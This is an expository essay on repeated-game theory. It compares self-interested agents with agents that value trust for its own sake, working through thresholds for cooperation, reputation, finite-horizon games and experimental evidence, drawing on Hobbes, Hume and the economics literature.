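# Self-interested and trust-preserving agents in long repeated interactions: when they behave alike and when they differ

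## The two agents and what it means for them to behave the same

Game theorists study long relationships as repeated games, in which the same people or firms repeatedly face the same choice and each could gain today by betraying the other. An agent that cares only about its own payoff may still cooperate in such a relationship, because if it betrayed the other side, it would lose that side's future cooperation. An agent that values trust for its own sake would cooperate too. Philosophers argued about the difference long before game theory existed, usually as a question about prudence, asking whether someone who considers only his own long-run interest ever has good reason to break his word.

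In the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition), Thomas Hobbes argues that even a self-interested man has reason to keep his covenants. He is answering a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to keep or break covenants according to what benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody survives without allies, and that a man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable. A society would accept or keep him only by mistake, and he can't count on other people's mistakes. The argument depends on other people finding out what he did.

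David Hume's "sensible knave" is more selective about when to cheat. In the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751, reproduced at Hume Texts Online), the knave follows honesty as a general rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admits that it is hard to answer anyone who finds this reasoning persuasive. He says that honest people feel an antipathy to treachery that no profit outweighs, and that knaves tend to give in to one temptation too many and permanently lose everyone's trust.

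Of these replies, only the appeal to antipathy to treachery would still work if nobody ever found out about the betrayal. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf 2007) examines the reply about lost reputation, modelling a community that repeatedly plays a "Covenant Game" to see when reputation alone can enforce promises. *The Invisible Foole* considers a Foole who is harder to answer because he can break faith without harming his reputation, and concludes that Hobbes's answer to him is inconclusive.

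Hobbes also distinguished between the two agents. He wrote that a man who refrains from injustice out of fear does nothing wrong but is still unrighteous, because he acts for the advantage he expects and not because the action is just. Someone who saw only his actions could not tell him from a righteous man.

### Two games and some vocabulary

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With a common choice of numbers the payoffs are these, the agent's first:

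| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard names for the payoffs: temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Whatever the partner does, the agent gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. With these numbers, steady cooperation is also better than taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each player an average of 2.5 a round.

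In many relationships only one side can betray the other. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, models this with a trust game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer first decides whether to trust the seller, and if he does not, both get 0. If he does, the seller chooses between high and low effort. Low effort is the betrayal, which gives the seller 1 and makes the buyer lose c. High effort gives the seller 1 − θ and the buyer b, where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is what the seller gives up by honouring the trust. Suppose θ = 0.4 and b = c = 1. The seller then gets 0.6 for honouring trust and 1 for betraying it. The buyer should trust only if he thinks the probability of high effort is at least c/(b + c), which is one half here. If they play only once, the seller would betray, so the buyer does not trust him and both get 0.

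Either of these can serve as a stage game, the single interaction that the players repeat. The discount factor δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30. δ can also be the probability that there will be another round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics hardly changes under this reading. A relationship that continues with probability 0.9 after each round lasts ten rounds on average.

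A strategy for a repeated game specifies an action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a (Nash) equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only his own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Repetition adds many more, a result known as the folk theorem. In one of them, both players use "grim trigger", which means they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. If they are patient enough, neither gains by defecting, and the equilibrium path, meaning what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies, is unbroken cooperation. The threat of endless punishment sustains this cooperation, but the punishment itself is off the path and never happens.

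Monitoring is what partners learn about past actions. It is perfect for a lender who sees whether each instalment arrives, but imperfect for a patient who sees only whether he recovers, since recovery depends on luck as well as on the doctor's care. When partners are unsure what sort of agent they face, the possible sorts are called types. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2020) uses two types, a strategic type that maximises its discounted average payoff and a commitment type that plays one fixed action in every round. For example, a customer may not know whether a shopkeeper gives correct change because he has worked out that it is profitable or because he would never do anything else.

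### The self-interested agent and three trust-preserving ones

A self-interested agent chooses whatever maximises its own discounted payoff and gives no weight to keeping faith for its own sake. It can still value being trusted very highly as a source of future payoffs. "Payoff" here means material return, such as profit or the money earned in an experiment. If it covered everything an agent cares about, an agent that hates treachery would also be maximising its payoff, and the definition would not distinguish the two agents.

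A trust-preserving agent honours trust even when it would gain from betrayal. Game theorists have modelled such an agent in at least three ways that are not equivalent.

One version, the commitment type of reputation models, follows a fixed rule. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe such types as having no payoffs and simply playing a specified strategy. In most of the literature, that strategy is to take the same action in every round, whatever has happened before. Mailath and Samuelson add that the line between these types and payoff-maximising agents is less sharp than it looks, since one could give a commitment type a payoff of 1 for playing its action and 0 for anything else. But the payoffs must make sticking to the rule the best course in the whole repeated game, not just in a single round.

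Another version bears a finite inner penalty, m, when it betrays trust. In a game where honouring trust yields r and betraying it yields 1, the penalty affects the agent's choice only if m is greater than 1 − r (Güth and Kliemt, 2004). In the trust game above, r is 0.6, so m must exceed 0.4. A seller with m = 0.3 gets 0.6 from honouring trust and 0.7 from betraying it, after subtracting the penalty. It therefore betrays in a one-off encounter and does not count as trust-preserving at these stakes.

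The seller's scruples may still matter once the game repeats, because they reduce the temptation that future trade has to outweigh. Dividing both of that seller's felt payoffs by 0.7 makes it strategically equivalent to one of Pei's sellers with θ of about 0.14 instead of 0.4. Pei's sellers differ in how much they gain by betraying, but all of them gain something, and buyers do not know which kind they have met.

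The remaining version is the conditional cooperator, which cooperates if its partner does, even in the last round. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing what the other has done. A second mover who reciprocates cooperation in every round, including the last, shows what they call strong reciprocity. One who reciprocates until the last round and then defects is building a reputation. When the players move simultaneously, the two types are harder to tell apart, because a conditional cooperator who expects its partner to defect will defect too. A player who stops cooperating near the end may be self-interested and have nothing left to gain from cooperating, or may be a conditional cooperator who has lost confidence in its partner.

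Suppose a windfall raises the seller's payoff from betrayal from 1 to 10. A seller with m = 0.5, which was enough to prevent betrayal at the old stakes, now betrays. A fixed-rule seller does not, because its conduct never depended on payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner begins to defect in every round, an agent whose fixed rule is always to cooperate keeps cooperating, while a conditional cooperator stops.

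The choice of version also changes how everyone else behaves. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) compares two kinds of doubt about a partner in a game of known length. If one player might be an agent able to play only tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's previous move), the number of rounds with defection has a fixed limit, however long the game, in every equilibrium of the kind studied in the paper. If the doubt is whether the partner enjoys mutual cooperation, long cooperation requires doubt on both sides, and even then it is possible but not guaranteed. A theorem about fixed-rule agents may therefore be false for agents with a conscience, and a result about one kind of agent needs a separate proof for the other.

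### Same record, same strategy, same frequency

"The two agents behave the same" can mean several things. It can mean that they did the same things in the rounds that took place, with the partners they actually had. It can mean that their strategies match, so that they would act alike after every possible history. Or it can mean that one takes each action as often as the other over the life of the relationship.

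Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation show how far apart the first two claims are. Put an agent of either kind with a partner that never defects first and the record is the same, cooperation in every round for as long as anyone cares to watch. Now let the partner defect once, in round three:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | C | D | C | C | |
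| Tit-for-tat agent | C | C | C | D | C | 14 |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C | 12 |

The agents differed all along in what they would do after a defection, but it took one defection to reveal the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a player using tit-for-tat can never tell apart two partners who are both unwilling to defect first, and so gives up the chance to exploit an unconditional cooperator. The entry also describes a sequence of three moves, starting with a defection, that identifies which of a list of well-known strategies a partner is using. But if the partner is playing grim trigger, the opening defection ends any hope of cooperating with it.

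Pei remarks that researchers, too, can usually see one realised path of a player's actions but not the strategy that generated it. Differences between records can also mislead when agents randomise. Two sellers who each honour trust with probability two thirds have the same strategy but will almost certainly leave different records.

The claim about averages is the easiest to misread, because sellers who behave very differently can have nearly the same average. Li and Pei define the discounted frequency of an action as the expected sum, over all rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of (1 − δ)δ^t for each round in which the agent takes it. Early rounds weigh more, and the weights add up to 1. If δ is again 0.9, a seller who betrays its first customer and honours trust from then on has a discounted frequency of honouring of 0.9. A seller who honours trust for 22 rounds and then betrays every later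 customer also has a frequency of 0.90, to two decimal places.

Researchers can sometimes infer people's strategies from their choices, but two agents with the same strategy may have different motives. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had subjects state their strategies directly and then tested whether statistical methods could recover them from round-by-round choices. The methods worked fairly well under some conditions, and most of the strategies people chose were one of three simple ones, always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Reuben and Suetens object to earlier estimates of this kind because a player could follow tit-for-tat or grim trigger either to protect future earnings or because they would reciprocate anyway. Two agents with the same strategy in one game may also choose different strategies if the stakes rise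 or the chance of another round falls.

### Two meanings of reputation

Reputation usually keeps a self-interested agent honest, and Mailath and Samuelson distinguish two ways game theorists use the word. In the first, they say, it interprets an equilibrium and adds nothing to the formal analysis. For example, if two players follow grim trigger, they cooperate in every round, and an onlooker may say that each maintains a reputation for cooperating and would lose it by defecting. But nobody in the model learns anything, and after any number of honest rounds the game ahead is identical to the game at the start. So in the theory, a customer has no more reason to expect honesty now than on the first day.

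In the other, reputation is a belief about the agent's hidden type, measured as the probability partners assign to it being the commitment type, given its record. Suppose customers start out 1% sure that a seller is committed to honesty, and think a strategic seller would be honest half the time. Each honest round then doubles the odds that the seller is committed, and after seven rounds the customers are about 56% sure. If they instead think a strategic seller would imitate the committed one perfectly, honest conduct is no evidence either way, and they are still only 1% sure after a thousand honest rounds.

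Whether a long clean record should change anyone's mind depends on what a self-interested agent would have done in the same position. For each kind of relationship, we therefore need to work out whether a self-interested agent and a stated version of the trust-preserving agent would act alike, given how long the relationship will last and what partners can see. If they would, we also need to know whether their records, their strategies or only their frequencies match, which assumptions the match depends on, and what someone would have to observe to tell the two agents apart.

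## Two partners who see each other's every move

A self-interested agent has the most reason to keep faith when its partner sees every betrayal, can respond to it in the next round, and never knows which round will be the last. Take two players in the prisoner's dilemma above, where T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each sees everything the other has done, and the chance of another round is always δ, however long they have played. (If both knew when the last round would come, the argument below would fail.)

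### How patient the agent has to be

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. If the agent always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects now, it gets 5 once. The partner then defects forever, and the agent can do no better than defect too, since 1 is more than 0. So the agent prefers to cooperate if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

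With these payoffs the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14.

The agent gains nothing by waiting for a better moment to defect. After ten rounds of cooperation, the expected number of remaining rounds is the same as at the start, so the agent makes the same choice. It never defects if it is above the threshold, and it defects in the first round if it is below. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, points out that this depends on a constant chance of ending. If the game is sure to end before some date, even an uncertain one, the time left shrinks and the players face something like a finite game.

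A threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet. Rasmusen gets the same figure from different payoffs (10 for betrayal, 5 for cooperation, 0 for mutual defection) and notes that it equals a discount rate of 100% per round. If a round lasts a year and the relationship is sure to continue, only someone who would take 50 cents now over a dollar next year would betray.

### Giving the other agent a conscience

Now take an agent that bears an inner cost g each time it defects against a partner who is cooperating. This is the same idea as the seller's penalty m. Defecting against a partner who is already defecting costs it nothing, because there is no trust left to betray. Its first defection is therefore worth T − g, every later one is worth P, and the threshold becomes

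δ ≥ (T − g − R)/(T − g − P).

If g = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Below 1/3 both agents betray a grim-trigger partner, and above 1/2 both cooperate, so they differ only when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2. At δ = 0.4, the self-interested agent defects at once, while the agent with a conscience cooperates even though betrayal would have given it a higher material payoff. It is trust-preserving in that relationship, but it would still betray in a one-off encounter, where betrayal is worth 4 to it after guilt and cooperation is worth 3. Once g reaches 2, the threshold is zero, and the agent cooperates with a cooperating partner at any δ, as an agent with a fixed rule of cooperating would.

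When δ is above 1/2 and the partner plays grim trigger, the self-interested agent and the agent with a conscience both cooperate until someone defects, and both defect after that. They therefore leave the same record, and they would also act alike after every other possible history. The fixed-rule cooperator would differ from them only after its partner had defected.

At δ = 0.4 the partner must also be willing to cooperate, and a self-interested partner would not be. Two agents with g = 1 could cooperate, but only if each had some way of knowing the other's g. In *Patience or Fairness*, Duffy and Munoz-Garcia (2012) modeled players who care about fairness. They found that this concern substitutes for patience, sustaining cooperation at lower discount factors, and that players can cooperate under a wider range of conditions if they know each other's preferences.

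The partner's strategy matters too. Grim trigger is the harshest possible response to a defection. A partner playing tit-for-tat punishes one defection with one defection, and the agent can then restore cooperation by accepting the sucker's payoff for a single round. A self-interested agent that does this gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so defecting is better for it when 5 > 3 + 3δ, that is, when δ is below 2/3. At δ = 0.6, it therefore cooperates with a grim-trigger partner but exploits a tit-for-tat partner. The agent with g = 1 gets 4 instead of 5 from the betrayal, so it cooperates with both. With a tit-for-tat partner, the two agents differ for every δ between 1/3 and 2/3, twice the range in which they differ with a grim-trigger partner, so it is easier to tell them apart by how they treat a forgiving partner.

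### Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

The grim-trigger result is a special case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave a simple proof that players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to some equilibrium of the single round, if δ is close enough to 1. They follow that outcome until somebody deviates, and then play the single-round equilibrium forever. A deviation brings one limited gain but a loss in every later round, and with δ high enough the total loss is larger. The threat is also credible, because playing the single-round equilibrium forever is in each player's interest if the others are expected to do the same. Game theorists call an equilibrium "perfect" when its threats are credible in this sense after every history.

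Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to harsher punishments. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to. They proved that in a two-player game, a perfect equilibrium can yield any feasible average payoffs that exceed each player's minimax payoff, provided δ is close enough to 1.

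The proof is difficult because holding a player to his minimax may also hurt the punisher, sometimes more than the victim. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin have both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again, so departing only delays the return to better payoffs. With three or more players this may not work, so the others punish the deviator and afterwards receive a small permanent reward for doing so. That requires payoffs that can reward one player without rewarding everyone equally, which is the theorem's "full dimensionality" condition. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a game that violates this condition, three players always receive identical payoffs. Two of them can hold the third to 0 in a single round, but no perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff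 below 1/4.

None of this is needed in the prisoner's dilemma, because the worst a partner can do is defect, and the minimax payoff is 1, the same as in the single-round equilibrium. The punishment needn't last forever either. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection outweigh the gain from one betrayal, though one round does not quite.

The theorem concerns which patterns of play can be equilibria, and there are many. Permanent defection is one at every δ, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect. With these payoffs, taking turns exploiting each other, backed by the threat of permanent defection, is also an equilibrium for any δ of at least 1/4, including values at which steady cooperation is not. Rasmusen concludes that in an infinitely repeated game that meets the theorem's conditions, it is meaningless to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a perfect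 equilibrium, since almost any behaviour does.

So even with a long future, a self-interested agent cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate. Without that expectation, it may defect from the first round even at δ = 0.99, and so may a conditional cooperator or an agent with a conscience. The only trust-preserving agent sure to behave differently is one with a fixed rule of cooperating.

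A common way to allow for doubt about the partner is to consider only two strategies, grim trigger and permanent defection, and ask when grim trigger is the safer choice (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, *Facing the Grim Truth*, 2026). If the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be playing either, the threshold in our game rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for a self-interested agent and from 1/3 to 1/2 for an agent with g = 1. The doubt makes both agents more cautious, and they now differ when δ is between 0.5 and 0.6 rather than between 1/3 and 0.5. An observer who knew δ but not what the agents expected of their partners would look for the difference in the wrong range of δ.

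### Bigger temptations

So far every betrayal has been worth the same. Suppose that in one round, unexpectedly, the agent could gain G more by betraying its partner than by cooperating, after which the stakes would return to normal. In an ordinary round G is T − R, or 2. Betrayal costs the agent R − P in every later round, so the self-interested agent betrays if

G > δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is 18 at δ = 0.9 and 198 at δ = 0.99. The table shows how long a relationship must last to protect the partner against a temptation of a given size.

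| Gain from one betrayal (G) | Lowest δ at which the self-interested agent refuses | Expected length of the relationship in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 198 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,998 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

Whether a relationship is long enough therefore depends on the largest temptation that will come up in it, not on the number of rounds already played. A treasurer who has looked after a club's petty cash honestly for ten years has shown that she will not steal small sums, but a self-interested treasurer wouldn't have stolen them either. When the club sells its building and the proceeds pass through her account, the members can infer very little from those ten years about what she will do. It is also a problem if everyone can see the sale coming, because a betrayal that both sides expect on a certain date works much like a known last round.

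An agent with a conscience of fixed size is only slightly safer than a self-interested one. At δ = 0.9 and g = 1, it betrays once G exceeds 19 instead of 18, so only a temptation between 18 and 19 would distinguish the two. This fits a remark in *Fairness in Repeated Games* that people's concern for those who treat them well or badly influences behaviour most when the material stakes are small. But the inner penalty might grow with the size of the betrayal. If it were half of whatever the agent gained, the agent would refuse anything up to 36. The fixed-rule agent refuses every temptation, however large. I think how the penalty grows with the stakes matters more here than whether there is one, and ordinary rounds give no information about that growth.

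In many relationships, the temptation to cheat changes with circumstances. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, modelled firms that tacitly agree to keep prices high while demand fluctuates. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and they respond with price competition that eliminates its profits forever. Cheating is most tempting in a boom, because the gain depends on current demand while the punishment depends on average future demand.

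Suppose two firms each earn 10 in a normal period and 30 in a boom if they share the monopoly profit, and the two kinds of period are equally likely. By undercutting, a firm gains its rival's share, another 10 or 30. If δ is 0.55, the future profits at risk are worth less than 30, so either firm would undercut the full monopoly price in a boom. The firms do best by cutting the price in booms until each earns only about 15.7, which equals the value of the future profits a firm would lose by cheating, so neither cheats and no punishment takes place.

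These firms never break their agreement because they ask less of each other when temptation is high. Two firms that always honoured their agreements could keep the monopoly price in booms as well, so the two pairs would differ in the terms they agree to rather than in how often they betray each other. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price. When demand is high, these firms charge the competitive price and expect each other to do so. An outsider who didn't know about this understanding could easily mistake the price cut for a breach.

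The evidence from real industries is mixed. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) argues that the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices is consistent with its model. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later study of manufacturing industries, found little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the model predicts.

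### Needing the partner less

Hobbes's answer to the Foole relied on the claim that nobody survives without allies. In the threshold formula, this means P, the agent's payoff once cooperation has ended, must be well below R. Suppose the agent finds other customers or learns to do the partner's job itself, so that P rises from 1 to 2.5 while T and R stay the same. The threshold then rises from 0.5 to 2/2.5, or 0.8. If P reaches 3, the threshold is 1, and no horizon is long enough to sustain cooperation, because the agent does as well after a betrayal as it did before.

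| Agent's payoff without cooperation (P) | Threshold, self-interested agent | Threshold, agent with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can therefore keep faith for years and then betray its partner because it has become less dependent on the partner, even if its character, the partner's conduct and the size of the temptation haven't changed. A conscience delays the betrayal, but a small one delays it only slightly. At δ = 0.9, the self-interested agent betrays once P passes about 2.78, and the agent with g = 1 does so once P passes about 2.89. If P is 3, only an agent with g of at least 2 still keeps faith, because future losses no longer deter betrayal.

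An agent's growing independence from its partner is useful to watch for because it often happens without anyone staging a test. But it distinguishes a self-interested agent from a strongly trust-preserving one only if the partner stays and remains open to betrayal. A partner that sees the agent's alternatives improving may sensibly start to protect itself.

### How closely people follow the calculation

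All of these thresholds apply to an agent that calculates correctly. It is hard to tell whether people do in experiments with human partners, because they may cooperate out of concern for the partner or defect because they doubt the partner will cooperate. Duffy and colleagues removed both reasons by telling people they were playing against a computer that would follow grim trigger. Players earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 120 for betraying, 30 for mutual defection and 15 for being betrayed. The threshold is 45/90, again 0.5. The single best course is to cooperate in every round if δ is above the threshold and to defect in every round if it is below.

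Each participant played 24 repeated games, four at each of six values of δ. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz on the payoffs, the computer's strategy and the chance of continuing. In every round the screen showed δ and the move the computer would make. At the end they received a cent per point from six randomly chosen games. Duffy and colleagues ran this experiment with 100 students and 149 online workers, using values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. They later ran it with 101 other students in a laboratory, using values up to 0.85.

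| | Cooperated in round 1, δ = 0.1 | Cooperated in round 1, δ = 0.4 | Cooperated in round 1, highest δ | Made the best choice in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10% | over half | 76% (δ = 0.7) | 2 of 100 |
| Online workers | 26% | over half | 74% (δ = 0.7) | 1 of 149 |
| Students, longer games | 15% | nearly half | 78% (δ = 0.85) | 3 of 101 |

People clearly respond to the future, and the first group of students did so much more strongly than people do with human partners. Duffy and colleagues calculate from earlier experiments that inexperienced players facing each other would cooperate about 46% of the time at δ = 0.1 and 56% at δ = 0.7. But cooperation rises gradually with δ, whereas the theory predicts a jump from none to all at 0.5. Occasional slips don't explain the difference, since only 3 to 8% of each group made the best choice at least about 95% of the time.

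The cooperation at δ = 0.4 makes it harder to identify a trust-preserving agent. At that δ, always cooperating earns 125 points on average and always defecting earns 140. If the partner had been human, an observer could have concluded that people who cooperated were willing to give up at least 15 points to avoid betraying someone. But the partner was a computer, and participants' ratings of their own altruism, reciprocity and trust did not predict how often they cooperated. Duffy and colleagues attribute the pattern to inattention, with mistakes most common where the two choices are worth nearly the same. A modest conscience would also make a difference there, so a single choice near the threshold cannot separate conscience from error. Comparing how the same person treats a human partner and a computer at the same δ would be more informative.

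Participants also made the opposite mistake of defecting when cooperation would have earned them more. At δ = 0.7, about a quarter did so in the first round. Many others cooperated at first and defected later, apparently betting that the game was about to end, although the chance of its ending was the same in every round. Only 22 to 31% of participants in each group never switched to defection in this way, and the switch became more common with experience in the first two groups. With a human partner, an observer could take this mistake for self-interest or a loss of confidence.

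## A relationship with a known last round

Suppose two self-interested players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. In round 100 they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect, whatever has happened before. In round 99, each knows that nothing they do now will stop the other from defecting in round 100, so both defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to the first round. Each player earns 100 instead of the 300 they could have earned by always cooperating, and the same reasoning would lead them to defect in every round of a million-round game.

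Rasmusen shows that every Nash equilibrium of this game has the same outcome, even those that rely on threats nobody would carry out. Yet always defecting is not the best reply to every partner. An agent whose partner plays grim trigger does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns it 302, compared with 104 for defecting throughout. So the argument works only if each player is sure that the other is self-interested, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on.

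An agent that always cooperates behaves differently from these players in every round. A conditional cooperator that knows its partner is self-interested behaves as they do, because it expects the partner to defect and so defects too. In the trust game between buyer and seller, a self-interested seller may never betray the buyer, because a buyer who knows that the seller is self-interested never buys. The same buyer would buy every time from a seller it knew would always cooperate.

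The players must also be sure when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) point out in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* that this requires some chance, however tiny, that the game will go on for an arbitrarily long time.

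Milchtaich and Weiss keep the known ending but let preferences change. In their model, a history of cooperation makes defection less attractive, perhaps because betraying an old partner feels morally worse. Suppose that an inner penalty for betrayal starts at zero and grows by 0.1 with each round of mutual cooperation. In a game of 20 rounds, the penalty reaches only 1.9 by the last round, which is less than the gain of 2 from betrayal. Both players therefore defect in the last round, and so they defect in every earlier round too. In a game of 21 rounds, the penalty reaches 2, neither player gains by defecting in the last round, and cooperation throughout is an equilibrium. These players start out self-interested and become trust-preserving by the end. Someone who saw them cooperate in round 21 would be wrong to conclude that they would have cooperated as strangers in a single encounter.

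### A small doubt about the partner

People in experiments often cooperate for a while even when they know which round is the last. Kreps and colleagues showed that self-interested players could have good reason to do so if one of them slightly doubted that the other was self-interested. Suppose the agent is self-interested, but its partner thinks there is a 10% chance that it can only play tit-for-tat.

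The partner can cooperate until the agent first defects, then defect from then on. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the partner gets 3 in every round, 2 more than under mutual defection. If the agent is self-interested, the partner gets the sucker's payoff at most once, which is 1 less than mutual defection would give him in that round. With n rounds left, he can therefore expect at least 0.2n − 1 more than from mutual defection, which is 19 when n is 100.

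If the agent defects first, it proves that it isn't a tit-for-tat player. Both players then know that it is self-interested, and backward induction leads them to defect for the rest of the game. The agent gains at most 4 over mutual defection, and only once. If it copies tit-for-tat instead, its total can never be more than 5 below the partner's, because the partner can exploit it at most one more time than it exploits the partner. The partner's total grows with the number of rounds left, so the agent's does too. When enough rounds remain, copying tit-for-tat must therefore be worth more than defecting first.

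With these payoffs, the proof guarantees imitation whenever more than 62 rounds remain if the doubt is 10%, or more than 602 if it is 1%. The partner might still defect earlier, but each defection lowers his total and provokes one in return. He can't defect very often and still end up with the total he could have secured by cooperating, so the number of rounds with defection has a fixed limit that depends only on the payoffs and the size of the doubt. As the game gets longer, the share of rounds in which the self-interested agent acts differently from a real tit-for-tat player tends to zero.

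Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are far from tight. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the partner is certain of facing a tit-for-tat player, although defection should then occur only in the last round. In that round, the self-interested agent always defects, while a tit-for-tat player cooperates if its partner cooperated in the round before.

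Cooperation can last even when the partner knows that the agent is self-interested, if the agent isn't sure that he knows. The agent still plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he also gains from the cooperation. Long cooperation between two people is therefore no evidence that either believes in the other's good character.

Doubt about whether one player enjoys mutual cooperation is not enough to sustain cooperation if the other player is known to be self-interested. The self-interested player defects in the last round. Someone who enjoys mutual cooperation gets nothing from cooperating alone, so he defects in that round too, and cooperation unravels as before.

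### A borrower who will eventually default

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) works out when the imitation stops in a related game. A chain store faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than tolerating it, so by backward induction the store tolerates every one. Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store prefers to fight. In their equilibrium, even a store that does not prefer to fight would fight early competitors if they entered, so they stay away.

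The same reasoning applies to loans. Suppose a lender judges each loan on its own and lends if the chance of repayment is at least 0.5. A self-interested borrower gets 0 without a loan, 0.6 if he repays and 1 if he defaults. An honest borrower always repays. The lender initially puts the probability that the borrower is honest at 0.03, and both know how many loans are possible.

The self-interested borrower defaults on the last loan, so the lender needs to believe with probability at least 0.5 that the borrower is trust-preserving. With two loans left, a belief of 0.25 is enough. If the self-interested borrower repays the first of these with probability 1/3, the total chance of repayment is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is just enough for the lender to lend. Repayment then raises the belief from 0.25 to 0.5, just enough for the last loan. Each additional round halves the required belief,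 so with n loans left it is 0.5 to the power n.

The self-interested borrower is certain to repay as long as the lender's current belief is high enough for the next loan. With seven loans left, a belief of 0.03 is enough, because the next loan requires only 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. With six left, the next loan requires 0.5⁵, or 0.03125, so 0.03 falls just short. If the borrower were certain to repay now, the lender would learn nothing from the repayment and would refuse the next loan, so the borrower would do better to default. But if the borrower were certain to default, a repayment would convince the lender that he was honest, so he would do better to repay. In equilibrium, the borrower therefore randomises, defaulting just often enough for a repayment to raise the lender's belief to 0.03125.

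The table follows a borrower who has received and repaid every loan so far.

| Loans left, including this one | Lender's belief | Chance of getting the loan | Chance that a self-interested borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.03 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 100% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 40% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 40% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 40% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 40% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40% | 100% |

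With 20 possible loans, the two borrowers act alike for the first 14. With 1,000, they act alike for the first 994, and the lender's belief is still 0.03 after those 994 repayments.

The lender could tell the two types of borrower apart from the final loans, but most of these loans are never made. Once five loans are left, the lender is indifferent between lending and refusing, and lends only 40% of the time. This rate makes the self-interested borrower willing to randomise between repaying and defaulting, because repaying costs him 0.4 now and gives him a 40% chance of another loan worth 1. After one refusal, the lender's belief that the borrower is honest stays the same, but the belief he needs in order to lend doubles, so he never lends again. Even an honest borrower reaches the last loan only about 1% of the time. In the chain-store game, by contrast, a store that one competitor leaves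 alone can still prove itself against the next.

The timetable matches Kreps and Wilson's example, in which a competitor also stays out only if the chance of a fight is at least 0.5. If he thinks there is a 0.001 chance that the store prefers fighting, he stays out whenever more than ten rounds remain. By the rule above, the same belief makes imitation certain until ten rounds are left.

Their result assumes that the store adds up its payoffs without discounting and that being left alone in one town is worth more to it than a fight costs. If being left alone is worth less than a fight costs, the early rounds look the same but the endgame is more complicated. If the store discounts the future heavily enough, it gives in to the first competitor. The corresponding condition for the borrower is that δ is at least 0.4. Below that, the next loan is worth less to him than repayment costs, so he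 defaults on the first loan.

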